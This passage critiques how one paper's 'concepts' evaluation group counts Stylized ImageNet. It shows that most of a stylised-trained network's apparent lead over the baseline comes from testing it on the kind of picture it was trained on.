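The concepts group in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* has a related flaw because it includes Stylized ImageNet, which is hardly a distribution shift for a network trained on stylised pictures. The network trained on both photographs and stylised pictures averages 54.1% on the three concepts datasets, 21.6 percentage points above the baseline's 32.5%. Without Stylized ImageNet, it averages 35.6% and the baseline 30.1%, a lead of 5.5 points. The network still recognises renditions and sketches better than the baseline, but about three-quarters of its apparent advantage comes from being tested on the kind of picture it was trained on.
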